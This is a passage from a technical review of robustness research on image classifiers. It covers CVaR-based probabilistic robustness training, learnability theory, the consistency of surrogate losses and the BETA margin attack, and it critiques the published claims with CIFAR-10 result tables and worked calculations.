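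The training algorithm processes each batch of $B$ images as follows:

1. Draw $M$ random perturbations of each image and compute their losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_M$.
2. Update the image's own cut-off with
$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha-\eta_\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\text{number of losses at or above }\alpha}{\rho M}\Big).$$
3. Repeat these two steps $T$ times.
4. Take a gradient step in $\theta$ to lower the average of $[\ell_k-\alpha]_+/\rho$ over the batch.

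Perturbations with losses below $\alpha$ do not affect the network in step 4. Robey and colleagues used $M=20$ and $\eta_\alpha=1$, and found little benefit from more than ten inner steps.

These settings work badly for small tolerances. With $\rho=0.01$, about 82% of samples of 20 perturbations contain none from the worst 1%. The cut-off $\alpha$ also moves in huge jumps. The published steps don't give its starting value, but if it starts at 0, all 20 losses exceed it and the first update raises it to 99. It then falls by 1 per step and is still at 90 after ten steps in total. No realistic cross-entropy is that high, so the network would receive no gradient.

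Robey and colleagues report that larger training tolerances gave better probabilistic robustness, and suggest that training may be unstable when $\rho$ is small. They tried values of $\rho$ up to 4, although $\rho$ is a share of perturbations and cannot exceed 1. With $\rho$ above 1, the update lowers $\alpha$ at every step, regardless of the losses. Once $\alpha$ is below all the losses, step 4 lowers their plain average, multiplied by $1/\rho$. The algorithm then becomes ordinary training on random noise, with 20 noisy copies of each image and a smaller step size. The paper lists the candidate tolerances but not the one selected for each dataset, so it is unclear whether its results come from concentrating on the worst share of perturbations or from averaging over more noise.

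The abstract also claims that the method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but it gives no timings. Ten inner steps with 20 samples each require 200 evaluations of the network per image, while ten-step PGD requires ten evaluations and ten gradients. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 61 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 for CVaR training and 30 seconds for PGD training.

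### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each method and tested it with uniform noise and with PGD, both limited to $8/255$ per pixel. They estimated probabilistic accuracy by drawing 100 random perturbations of each test image. At $\rho=0.01$, an image counts as correct if the model misclassifies at most one of its 100 perturbed versions.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Probabilistic accuracy, $\rho=0.01$ |
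|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| Tilted loss | 93.19% | 8.93% | 76.46% |
| $L^q$ norm | 85.07% | 3.24% | 74.76% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| TRADES | 80.42% | 48.54% | 78.65% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

At $\rho=0.01$, CVaR training has the highest probabilistic accuracy, 5.65 points above DALE, and loses only about half a point of clean accuracy. That lead is smaller than the "more than six points" given in the paper's text. The lead is 5.10 points at $\rho=0.1$ and 6.43 at $\rho=0.05$, so it doesn't grow steadily as the tolerance shrinks, contrary to the paper's description.

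Most of this lead comes from clean accuracy. The CVaR network scores 9.4 points higher than the PGD-trained one on clean images but only 6.2 points higher on the probabilistic test. Dividing each network's probabilistic accuracy by its clean accuracy gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that also withstand noise. This share is 94% for CVaR training, 98% for PGD training and 84% for ordinary training. The PGD-trained network's correct predictions are therefore more stable, but a developer who wants the most correct answers under random noise would still choose the CVaR network.

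The noise-training baseline looks suspiciously weak because it does no better than ordinary training on the probabilistic test, even though it was trained on randomly perturbed images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later found a clear gain from training on uniform noise. A stronger baseline could shrink CVaR training's lead, especially if the tolerance selected for CVaR training made it a form of noise training.

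With 100 samples per image, the 1% test is also imprecise. A model that fails on 2% of perturbations around an image still has a 40% chance of passing. Averaging over 10,000 test images removes most of the random variation but not the tendency to pass such borderline cases.

The CVaR network's lead is smaller on the other datasets. On SVHN, its probabilistic accuracy at $\rho=0.01$ is 91.74%, compared with 89.92% for noise training, the best baseline. On MNIST, it is 98.54%, compared with 98.34% for PGD training. Under PGD attacks, the CVaR network's accuracy is 3.11% on SVHN and 26.03% on MNIST, while the best adversarially trained networks reach 54.89% and 94.76%.

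In a separate sweep, lowering the training tolerance raised accuracy under PGD and lowered clean accuracy, as expected of a method between the average and the worst case. But the network in the table is at the average-case end of that range, and its accuracy under PGD is even lower than that of an ordinarily trained network.

### Random noise and deliberate attacks

The same network can score 88.55% under noise and 0.71% under attack because random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost never harmful. For example, suppose a linear score weights every pixel equally, and an image stays correctly classified until the average pixel change in the harmful direction reaches $\varepsilon/10$. An attacker can reach that threshold by changing every pixel by a tenth of the permitted amount. Under uniform noise, the average change has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/96$, so the threshold is 9.6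 standard deviations away, and the probability of reaching it is below $10^{-21}$.

The same cancellation explains why requiring robustness with a 1% tolerance reduces accuracy so little in the Gaussian model. The requirement removes little more than a thin region near the decision boundary, and it leaves everything beyond that region open to attack. Training on random samples doesn't prevent these attacks either, because the samples never include the directions that PGD finds.

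A model that withstands every perturbation in $\Delta$ also passes the probabilistic test at any tolerance and for any distribution on $\Delta$. But a model that passes the probabilistic test can still fail on perturbations within the tolerance, and an attacker who can compute gradients will look for those.

An attacker without gradients may still fool a model by trying random perturbations until one works. If 1% of random perturbations fool the model and the attacker tries 100, at least one succeeds with probability 63%. A tolerance that looks strict for a single sensor reading can therefore be loose for a public service that accepts unlimited queries. The worst-case definition suits spam filters, malware detectors and other systems that face a motivated attacker.

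Probabilistic robustness suits errors that arise independently of the model, such as noise in a camera or measuring instrument. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) relates it to safety assurance and reliability modelling, where engineers estimate how often a system will fail. A failure rate is more useful for this than knowing that some perturbation would cause a failure.

The estimate is reliable only if the assumed distribution is realistic, though. Independent noise in each pixel almost never brightens a whole image, since the chance that all 3,072 values rise together is $2^{-3072}$. A network could therefore pass the uniform-noise test and still fail whenever the light gets brighter. An engineer who cares about brightness should instead draw a random brightness change, which is a single number. If that number is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ and only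 brightening does harm, a model with a 1% tolerance must still withstand brightening up to 98% of the maximum. With so few dimensions, being robust to most perturbations is nearly as hard as being robust to all of them.

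## Whether probabilistic robustness can be learned, and later tests of it

Robey and colleagues claimed that learning probabilistic robustness takes no more examples than learning ordinary accuracy, but they proved this only for a class of classifiers constructed for the proof. Other researchers have since found a class for which the claim is false.

### Proper and improper learning

A class of classifiers is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if some training method, given enough examples, very probably finds a classifier close to the best in the class. For any allowed error $\tau$ and failure probability $q$, a fixed number of examples must be enough for every data distribution.

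For ordinary classification errors, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the classifiers on a line that predict 1 to the right of a threshold and 0 to the left have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the left one of two points 1 and the right one 0.

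A learner is proper if it always returns a member of the class. Training a neural network of fixed design is proper, because training only adjusts the network's parameters. A learner that trains several such networks and takes a vote is improper, because the class may not contain a single network that behaves like the vote. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for some classes with finite VC dimension, no proper learner succeeds at worst-case robust learning.

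### A simple class that defeats every proper learner

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove the same for probabilistic robustness at every tolerance $\rho$ below 1. Their counterexample uses uniform noise on an ordinary norm ball and a class with VC dimension at most 1.

The construction resembles the one in the 2022 paper by Robey and colleagues, but adds a patch near each point that all the classifiers share. As before, the points have separate neighbourhoods and the correct label 1, and every classifier predicts 1 except on certain patches. The shared patch fills exactly a fraction $\rho$ of the neighbourhood, which uses up the whole tolerance. Each classifier also has tiny patches of its own near some of the points. At those points, its error rate rises just above $\rho$, so it fails. In the earlier construction,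 which has no shared patch, the tiny patches stay within the tolerance and cause no failures.

The classifiers can produce every pattern of failures on these points, although the class is very simple, with a VC dimension of at most 1. Patches that belong to different classifiers never overlap, so no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels.

The rest of the proof follows Montasser and colleagues. Suppose there are 300 points, and the class keeps only the classifiers that fail at exactly 100 of them. The data come from the 200 points where one of these classifiers succeeds, so that classifier has zero risk. A learner with 100 examples sees at most 100 of those 200 points. It must return a classifier that fails at 100 points, but it can't tell which unseen points belong to the data. Even if its classifier succeeds at every point it has seen, on average at least half of the failures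 land on the data, so the average risk is at least 25%.

A classifier that predicts 1 everywhere would avoid every failure, but it isn't in the class, so only an improper learner could return it. Adding examples doesn't help in general, because the same argument works with more points. Combining the constructions of all sizes gives one class that no proper learner can learn.

Both constructions are artificial and have little bearing on any particular neural network. Together they show that tolerating failures can reduce the number of examples needed to learn one class and make another, easily learnable class impossible for proper learners to learn. The general claim of equal sample complexity is therefore wrong for proper learners.

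### Losses that rise gradually

In the original definition, the loss jumps from 0 to 1 when the share $s$ of failing perturbations passes $\rho$. Raman and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is enough for proper learning if the loss instead changes gradually with $s$. One such loss is $\min(s/\rho,1)$, which is what CVaR gives when the underlying loss counts errors. Choosing the classifier with the lowest training loss then works, with a number of examples of order

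$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}\,L^2\ln(L/\tau)+\ln(1/q)}{\tau^2},$$

where $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ is the VC dimension and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of $1-2s$. For $\min(s/\rho,1)$, $L=1/(2\rho)$, which is 5 at a tolerance of 10% and 50 at 1%. Tightening the tolerance tenfold thus raises the main term of this bound more than a hundredfold.

In the counterexample, every classifier fails on at least a share $\rho$ of the perturbations of every point. All the classifiers therefore have a gradual loss of 1 at every point, so the learner cannot pick one that is worse than the others. The gradual loss, $\min(s/\rho,1)$, is never below the original 0-or-1 loss, so a classifier with a low gradual loss is also probabilistically robust in the original sense.

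Random noise can make a class with infinite VC dimension learnable. One example is the class of all classifiers that predict 1 except at finitely many points. They can label any finite set of points in every possible way, but noise spread over a region has zero probability of landing on the exceptions, so all these classifiers have the same loss.

Raman and colleagues also recover proper learning for the original loss by comparing the learner with a weaker benchmark. The learner minimises the training loss at a stricter tolerance $\rho^*<\rho$. On new data, its risk at tolerance $\rho$ is then close to the lowest risk that the class achieves at $\rho^*$. The required number of examples grows roughly as $1/(\rho-\rho^*)^2$, which is 40,000 for tolerances of 0.5% and 1%. The guarantee is empty in the counterexample, where every classifier fails at every point under any stricter tolerance, so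 the learner only has to match a risk of 100%.

A similar theorem shows that, with enough examples, a classifier that minimises the worst-case training error has a probabilistic risk not much above the lowest worst-case risk in the class, for any noise distribution on $\Delta$. This gives some theoretical support for using adversarial training against noise, although PGD only approximates the worst-case error.

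### Boundary length as a penalty

Bungert and colleagues study the same definition through the geometry of the decision boundary. For two classes, the worst-case error is the clean error plus the share of points that are correctly classified but lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. The second term behaves like the length of the boundary, weighted by how much data lies near it. Adversarial training therefore favours classifiers with short boundaries in regions where data are dense.

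The original probabilistic risk doesn't split this way, because it doesn't always count misclassified points as errors. Counting all of them restores the split, and the second term becomes the share of points that are classified correctly but have more than a fraction $\rho$ of their perturbations misclassified. Each point's loss is then the larger of its clean loss and its probabilistic loss.

For a flat boundary, the second term counts the correctly classified points within $v_\rho$ of the boundary, where $v_\rho$ is the same effective shift as in the Gaussian model.

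Bungert and colleagues also correct the claim that the original method interpolates between ordinary and worst-case training. As $\rho$ grows without limit in $\min(s/\rho,1)$, the original risk goes to zero for every classifier, and it does not equal the clean error at any value of $\rho$. The repaired risk does approach the clean error.

As $\rho$ goes to zero, the lowest possible risk approaches the lowest worst-case risk in both versions, under mild conditions and with no restriction on the classifiers. But a classifier that attains it may still be easy to attack. Bungert and colleagues give an example with three data points on a line:

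- The first has label 0 and 40% of the data.
- The second has label 0 and 20% of the data, and is less than $\varepsilon$ from the first.
- The third has label 1 and 40% of the data. Its neighbourhood overlaps the second point's but not the first's.

One classifier predicts 1 throughout the third point's neighbourhood and exactly at the second point, and 0 elsewhere. Its limiting probabilistic risk is 20%, the lowest possible, because noise around the first point has no chance of landing exactly on the second. An attacker can deliberately move the first point onto the second, so the robust error is 60%. A noise distribution that sometimes draws real data points from the neighbourhood removes this problem.

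### What the repair changes in practice

Bungert and colleagues adapted the 2022 code so that each image contributes either its estimated CVaR or its clean loss, whichever is larger. They trained both versions with the same settings on CIFAR-10 and averaged three runs. Probabilistic accuracy here uses a test tolerance of 1%:

| Training tolerance | Clean, original | Clean, repaired | Probabilistic, original | Probabilistic, repaired |
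|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.73% | 80.65% | 69.96% | 68.80% |
| 0.1 | 88.28% | 88.15% | 78.28% | 78.81% |
| 0.3 | 89.97% | 90.43% | 80.87% | 80.93% |
| 0.5 | 90.74% | 91.51% | 81.57% | 81.21% |

The repair makes little difference. The training tolerance matters much more, and training at 1% unexpectedly gives the worst result on the 1% test. None of these networks comes near the 88.55% that Robey and colleagues reported for CVaR training. This fits the suspicion that the earlier result came from a much looser training tolerance, but doesn't prove that.

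Bungert and colleagues also looked for misclassified images that the network classifies correctly under most perturbations. For most misclassified CIFAR-10 images, the network got all 100 random perturbations wrong, but for some it got a large share right. The repaired method did not clearly reduce the number of such images. They attribute this to the small samples used to estimate CVaR. The theoretical guarantee also applies to exact minimisers, which trained networks are not.

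### Is a special training method necessary?

In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. One of the methods, AT-PR from 2025, combines adversarial training with the goal of probabilistic robustness. It runs PGD from several starting points, then trains on the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region in which every input fools the network. Correcting a large region should lower the failure rate more than correcting an isolated point with a higher loss.

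Zhang and colleagues also added KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training that searches for perturbations using the KL divergence and trains on them with cross-entropy. They conclude that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for it.

That conclusion depends on which images count. Their score includes only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all test images that pass, which is closer to the measure in the 2022 paper. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel and a 1% tolerance, the results are:

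| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Pass rate, correct images | Pass rate, all images | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 3 |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0.1% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 33.5% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 49.5% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 48.4% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 27 |
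| AT-PR | 86.4% | 46.5% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 160 |

The adversarially trained networks are clearly the most stable among correctly classified images. When all images are counted, training on random noise does best, and it takes no longer than ordinary training. AT-PR takes about six times as long as KL-PGD and does slightly worse on clean images, under PGD, and when all images are counted.

Zhang and colleagues call it a potential inconsistency that the 2022 code includes misclassified images, because an image that stays misclassified under noise isn't meaningfully robust. But the formula in the 2022 paper compares each prediction with the true label, so such an image already counts as a failure. The benchmark also seems to depart from its own rule of counting only correctly classified images. It reports that the PGD-trained network's average accuracy under noise is 99.63% on test images and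 11.4 points higher on training images. If both scores followed the rule, the training score would be above 100%.

Adversarial training has a larger advantage when the noise is larger than expected. At 0.12 per pixel, four times the level in the table, the PGD-trained network keeps 94.9% of its correct predictions on average, and the noise-trained network keeps 70.5%. Multiplying these rates by clean accuracy narrows the PGD-trained network's lead to about 80% versus 66%.

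The CVaR network's 33.5% accuracy under PGD is probably not real robustness. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the differences between class scores, so PGD probably missed adversarial examples.

### Adversarial samples with the weights reversed

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues, who include two of the *PRBench* researchers, start from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They write it with the KL divergence between two distributions, one centred on the original image and one that favours high losses. Substituting the definitions cancels most of the terms and leaves Markov's inequality:

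$$\mathbb P_\delta[\text{failure}]\le\frac{\mathbb E_\delta[\ell(\delta)]}{\ell_{\min}},$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss at any input that the network gets wrong. With cross-entropy, $\ell_{\min}$ is at least $\ln2\approx0.69$, because the correct class then has a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.007 under noise therefore guarantees a failure rate of about 1% or less.

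The numerator is the objective of ordinary noise training. The method estimates its gradient by drawing perturbations from a distribution that favours high losses, then weighting each in proportion to $e^{-c\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $c$ sets how strongly the sampler favours high losses. For example, with $c=1$, the sampler is about 18 times as likely to draw a perturbation with a loss of 3 as an otherwise equally likely one with a loss of 0.1, and the weights cancel this preference exactly.

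The method would therefore amount to training with Gaussian noise if it had unlimited samples, but with a small batch of high-loss perturbations it behaves more like adversarial training, because the batch may contain no typical noise for the weights to shift to. Zhang and colleagues report that the method consistently improves probabilistic robustness and that the same weights also help PGD training.

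### How many perturbations does a test need?

Suppose a network fails on a share $p$ of the random perturbations of an image. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ after $n$ successes is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n,$$

since $\ln0.05\approx-3$. After 100 successes the bound is 2.95%, so 100 perturbations cannot establish a failure rate below 1% even if the network gets all of them right. The test that Robey and colleagues used also passes an image with one failure in 100, for which the upper bound is 4.7%.

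Showing with 95% confidence that an image meets a 1% tolerance takes 299 perturbations without a failure, and a 0.1% tolerance takes 2,995. Allowing no failures also rejects many good images. An image with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 draws. Using 473 draws and allowing one failure gives the same confidence at a 1% tolerance and cuts the chance of rejecting that image to 8%.

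The average failure rate over a dataset is much easier to estimate, because 100 perturbations of each of 10,000 images give a million trials. But an average of 1% could mean that the model fails on 1% of each image's perturbations, or on every perturbation of 1% of the images. At a 1% tolerance, every image passes in the first case and 99% pass in the second.

For a tolerance of one in a million, simple sampling would need about three million perturbations per image. Webb and colleagues, who proposed measuring robustness by failure probability before the Penn work, designed an estimator for such rare failures. Splitting methods write a small probability as a product of larger ones, each of which takes far fewer samples to estimate. They first estimate how often noise brings the image somewhat closer to a wrong prediction, then how often further noise brings those cases closer still. Six stages,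 each with a probability of one in ten, give a final probability of one in a million.

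## Why attacker and defender should optimise different losses

A year after the work on probabilistic robustness, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) return to worst-case robustness in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, but change what the attacker maximises. Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game because the attacker tries to raise the same loss, usually cross-entropy, that the defender tries to lower. Robey and colleagues argue that sharing a loss in this way "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier. They are right that cross-entropy can mislead an attacker, but the usual training loss still guarantees more than they acknowledge.

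### An attacker who prefers a harmless perturbation

Both attacker and defender care about classification errors, and cross-entropy is only a substitute for the error count. It is a sound substitute for the defender because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the error count, so making it small also makes errors rare. The attacker wants more errors, but raising this bound doesn't necessarily raise the error count.

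Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct class probability 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.11=2.21$. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and fails to cause an error.

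The paper's appendix gives a complete classifier with the same problem. It takes two inputs and gives its three classes the scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. At $x=(0,-1)$ the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move $x$ by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at $\delta=(0,0.8)$, where the loss is 0.97, but the attack fails because the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the first class still has the highest. The perturbation $\delta=(0.57,0.57)$ has a lower loss of 0.92, but it succeeds because the scores are 0.43, $-0.57$ and 0.57 and the third class now has the highest. Cross-entropy is higher here when both wrong classes score close to the correct one, although the attack only needs one of them to score above it.

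### The negative margin and BETA

Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the negative margin, a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score:

$$M_j(\delta)=f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y,\qquad j\ne y.$$

The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but at the perturbation that this attacker chooses:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^\star),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^\star\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \max_{j\ne y}M_j(\delta).$$

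This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with a second optimisation inside its constraint. The game is no longer zero-sum because the attacker and defender have different objectives.

Proposition 1 justifies the attacker's objective. The negative margin is a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, and the attacker maximises it over all wrong classes and all allowed perturbations. If the maximum is positive, some wrong class outscores the correct one at the maximising perturbation $\delta^\star$, so $x+\delta^\star$ is an adversarial example. If it is negative, the correct class has the highest score for every perturbation in $\Delta$, so no adversarial example exists. Unlike the error count, the margin has a gradient that an attacker can follow.

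The attack, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), works as follows:

1. For each wrong class $j$, start from a random perturbation $\delta_j$ in $\Delta$.
2. Take gradient steps that raise $M_j(\delta_j)$, projecting back into $\Delta$ after each one.
3. Return the $\delta_j$ with the largest negative margin.

In the three-class example, BETA runs one attack towards the second class and one towards the third. Both succeed, with a margin of 0.13.

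The training method BETA-AT runs BETA on each training image, then updates $\theta$ to lower the cross-entropy at the perturbation BETA returns. DALE's perturbation step could already use a different loss from the one on clean images, but BETA-AT is the first of the Penn methods to separate the attacker's loss from the defender's on principle.

Separating the losses has a mathematical drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. When attacker and defender share a loss, the defender can treat the perturbation as fixed while computing a gradient in $\theta$, because the perturbation already maximises the loss and a small shift in it has no first-order effect. With different losses, the shift generally does have a first-order effect. For example, let the attacker's best response be $\delta=\theta$ and the defender's loss be $\delta^2-\theta$. Allowing for the response, the loss is $\theta^2-\theta$,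 which is lowest at $\theta=0.5$. A defender who treats $\delta$ as fixed computes a slope of $-1$ everywhere and keeps raising $\theta$ forever. BETA-AT treats the perturbation as fixed, so its steps only approximate the gradient of the problem it is meant to solve.

*A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) also gives the learner and attacker separate losses, and uses algorithms designed for two-level problems. In its tests, these algorithms generally did better than PGD training and TRADES. But the optimisation method differed as well as the losses, so the tests don't isolate the benefit of separate losses.

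### What the usual loss still guarantees

The claim that cross-entropy voids all guarantees is too strong, and a short calculation shows why. As in the earlier bound on failures under noise, the cross-entropy of a misclassified input is at least $\ln2\approx0.69$. Dividing the loss by $\ln2$ therefore gives an upper bound on the error count. With $\delta^\star$ as the margin-maximising perturbation,

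$$\text{robust error}\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta^\star)]}{\ln2}\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(\delta)\big]}{\ln2}.$$

The middle quantity is the BETA-AT objective and the right-hand one is the usual robust risk, both divided by $\ln 2$. So the usual objective is also an upper bound on the robust error, but a looser one. If a network's average worst-case cross-entropy is 0.07, at most about 10% of inputs have an adversarial example, whichever loss an attacker optimises.

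Both bounds require an exact maximum, which neither PGD nor BETA is guaranteed to find for a deep network. The bounds are also useful only when the loss is small. On CIFAR-10, where attacks cause models to misclassify about half of the test images, either bound may well exceed 100%.

With two classes there is nothing to choose between the objectives. Cross-entropy is then $\ln(1+e^{M})$, which rises with the single negative margin $M$, so both attackers want the same perturbation. With $K$ classes it is

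$$\ell=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{M_j}\Big).$$

Maximising cross-entropy is the same as maximising $\ln\sum_{j\ne y} e^{M_j}$, which is at least the largest margin and at most the largest margin plus $\ln(K-1)$. The best perturbation for cross-entropy therefore has a largest margin within $\ln(K-1)$ of the best possible. In the three-class example the shortfall is 0.33, against a limit of $\ln2\approx0.69$. For ten classes the limit is 2.2, so an exact cross-entropy attacker can miss only images whose best achievable margin lies between 0 and 2.2. For 1,000 classes the limit is 6.9, so the criticism matters more.

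Robey and colleagues also write that the maximum loss can be arbitrarily large even when the attack fails. For cross-entropy, this is possible only if the number of classes grows without limit. If the correct class ranks first among $K$ classes, its probability is at least $1/K$, so the loss is at most $\ln K$. On a ten-class problem, any perturbation that pushes the loss above $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ has fooled the classifier.

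### Does minimising the loss minimise the error?

An upper bound is most useful when training can make it small. If the classes overlap under attack, the lowest possible loss is well above zero, and a classifier that nearly reaches it might still make more errors than necessary. A loss is consistent if, whenever the expected loss of a sequence of classifiers approaches its minimum, their error rate also approaches its minimum. Calibration is a related property that applies to one input at a time.

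Without an attacker, calibration and consistency are equivalent, and theorists have long known that the common convex losses have both properties. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that with an attacker, calibration no longer guarantees consistency, and no convex loss has either property.

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) adapts the counterexample. Let both classes be equally common and spread evenly over the same ball, and let the attacker be able to move any point in the ball to any other. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by giving every input the same label. Take a classifier with a score of $1/n$ at the centre of the ball and $-1/n$ everywhere else, where a positive score means the first class. The attacker moves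 every point of the first class off the centre and every point of the second class onto it, so the robust error is 100%. Yet because the scores shrink as $n$ grows, the expected logistic loss under attack approaches $\ln2$, the lowest value any classifier can reach here.

Frank and Niles-Weed then find the exact condition that rules this out. Write $\phi(z)$ for the loss when the correct class has score $z$ in a two-class problem. The loss is consistent under attack for every data distribution exactly when

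$$\inf_z\ \tfrac12\big(\phi(z)+\phi(-z)\big)<\phi(0).$$

In other words, where the two classes are equally likely, a score that favours either one must give a lower average loss than a score of zero. Scores near zero are then never optimal, so a small change in score can't flip an optimal classifier's prediction. No convex loss meets this condition, because the average of its values at $z$ and $-z$ is never below its value at 0. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{z-1})$ meets it, since its value at $z=0$ is 0.73 and the average tends to 0.5 for extreme scores. So does a ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at $z=0$ to 0 at some positive score and is flat on both sides. Both losses are flat or nearly flat for badly misclassified points, so those points contribute little or no gradient during training.

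The counterexample is an extreme case, and *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) examines when ordinary convex losses fail. According to the summary in Frank's *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker stays consistent on data with a probability density exactly when the most robust classifier is essentially unique. Equivalently, at least one optimal attack must leave no region of positive probability in which the two classes are equally likely.

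Dobriban and colleagues' two equally common Gaussian classes pass this test when $\varepsilon<\|\mu\|$. After the optimal attack, the classes are equally likely only on the hyperplane halfway between them, which has zero probability, so the logistic loss is consistent. When $\varepsilon\ge\|\mu\|$, the attacker can make the two distributions identical and the loss is no longer consistent, but no classifier does better than chance in that case.

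Frank also bounds how fast the error falls as the loss approaches its minimum. If a classifier with zero robust error exists, the robust error is at most the robust risk divided by $\phi(0)$. For the logistic loss, $\phi(0)=\ln2$, which gives the bound above. If CIFAR-10 classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest, inconsistency doesn't limit adversarial training on photographs.

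Separating the two losses doesn't fix the inconsistency either, because with two classes BETA-AT has the same objective as ordinary adversarial training with cross-entropy, so the counterexample applies to both. Robey and colleagues leave an analysis of BETA in light of Frank and Niles-Weed's results to future work. For more than two classes, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proposes a family of smooth losses for adversarial training and proves bounds that hold within a restricted set of models instead of over all possible functions.

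### BETA as an attack

Attacks that maximise margins, such as Carlini–Wagner, predate BETA. Gowal and colleagues reported in 2019 that attacking each wrong class in turn measures robustness more accurately. AutoAttack includes APGD-T, a targeted attack that maximises a rescaled margin. Robey and colleagues point out that Gowal and colleagues developed theory only for linear functions and didn't train networks with their attack. Proposition 1 extends the justification to any classifier, although its proof follows almost directly from the definition of an error.

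Robey and colleagues ran BETA for 30 steps on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, at $\varepsilon=8/255$. The models' accuracy was between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack. On the leading model, it was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. BETA was 5.11 times as fast on average. They later describe BETA as about five times as "effective" as AutoAttack, which the accuracies contradict.

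APGD-T, which also had 30 steps and one start, is a more informative comparison. It matched or beat BETA on all nine models, by at most 0.13 points. BETA therefore doesn't improve on the existing targeted attack for measuring robustness, but it is simpler because it needs only a standard optimiser and no rules for adjusting the step size.

The paper's other experiments suggest how much cross-entropy misleads an attacker. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 was 45.91% accurate under 40-step PGD and 43.64% accurate under ten-step BETA. For networks trained with TRADES and MART, BETA lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points more than PGD did. These are real weaknesses in PGD as a test, but BETA's extra computation may explain some of the difference. Its ten steps towards each of nine wrong classes take 90 gradient steps from nine random starts, compared with 40 steps for PGD.

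### Training with BETA

Adversarially trained networks often get worse if training goes on too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this pattern, now known as robust overfitting, on four image datasets and with both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. Robust accuracy on test images typically peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. The practical remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues showed that early stopping alone matches the gains from virtually all previously published improvements to adversarial training.

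Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's use of the wrong loss, and report that BETA-AT eliminates it. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested both the best checkpoint, chosen by early stopping, and the last one:

| Training method | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
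| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 48.41% | 41.55% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02% | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

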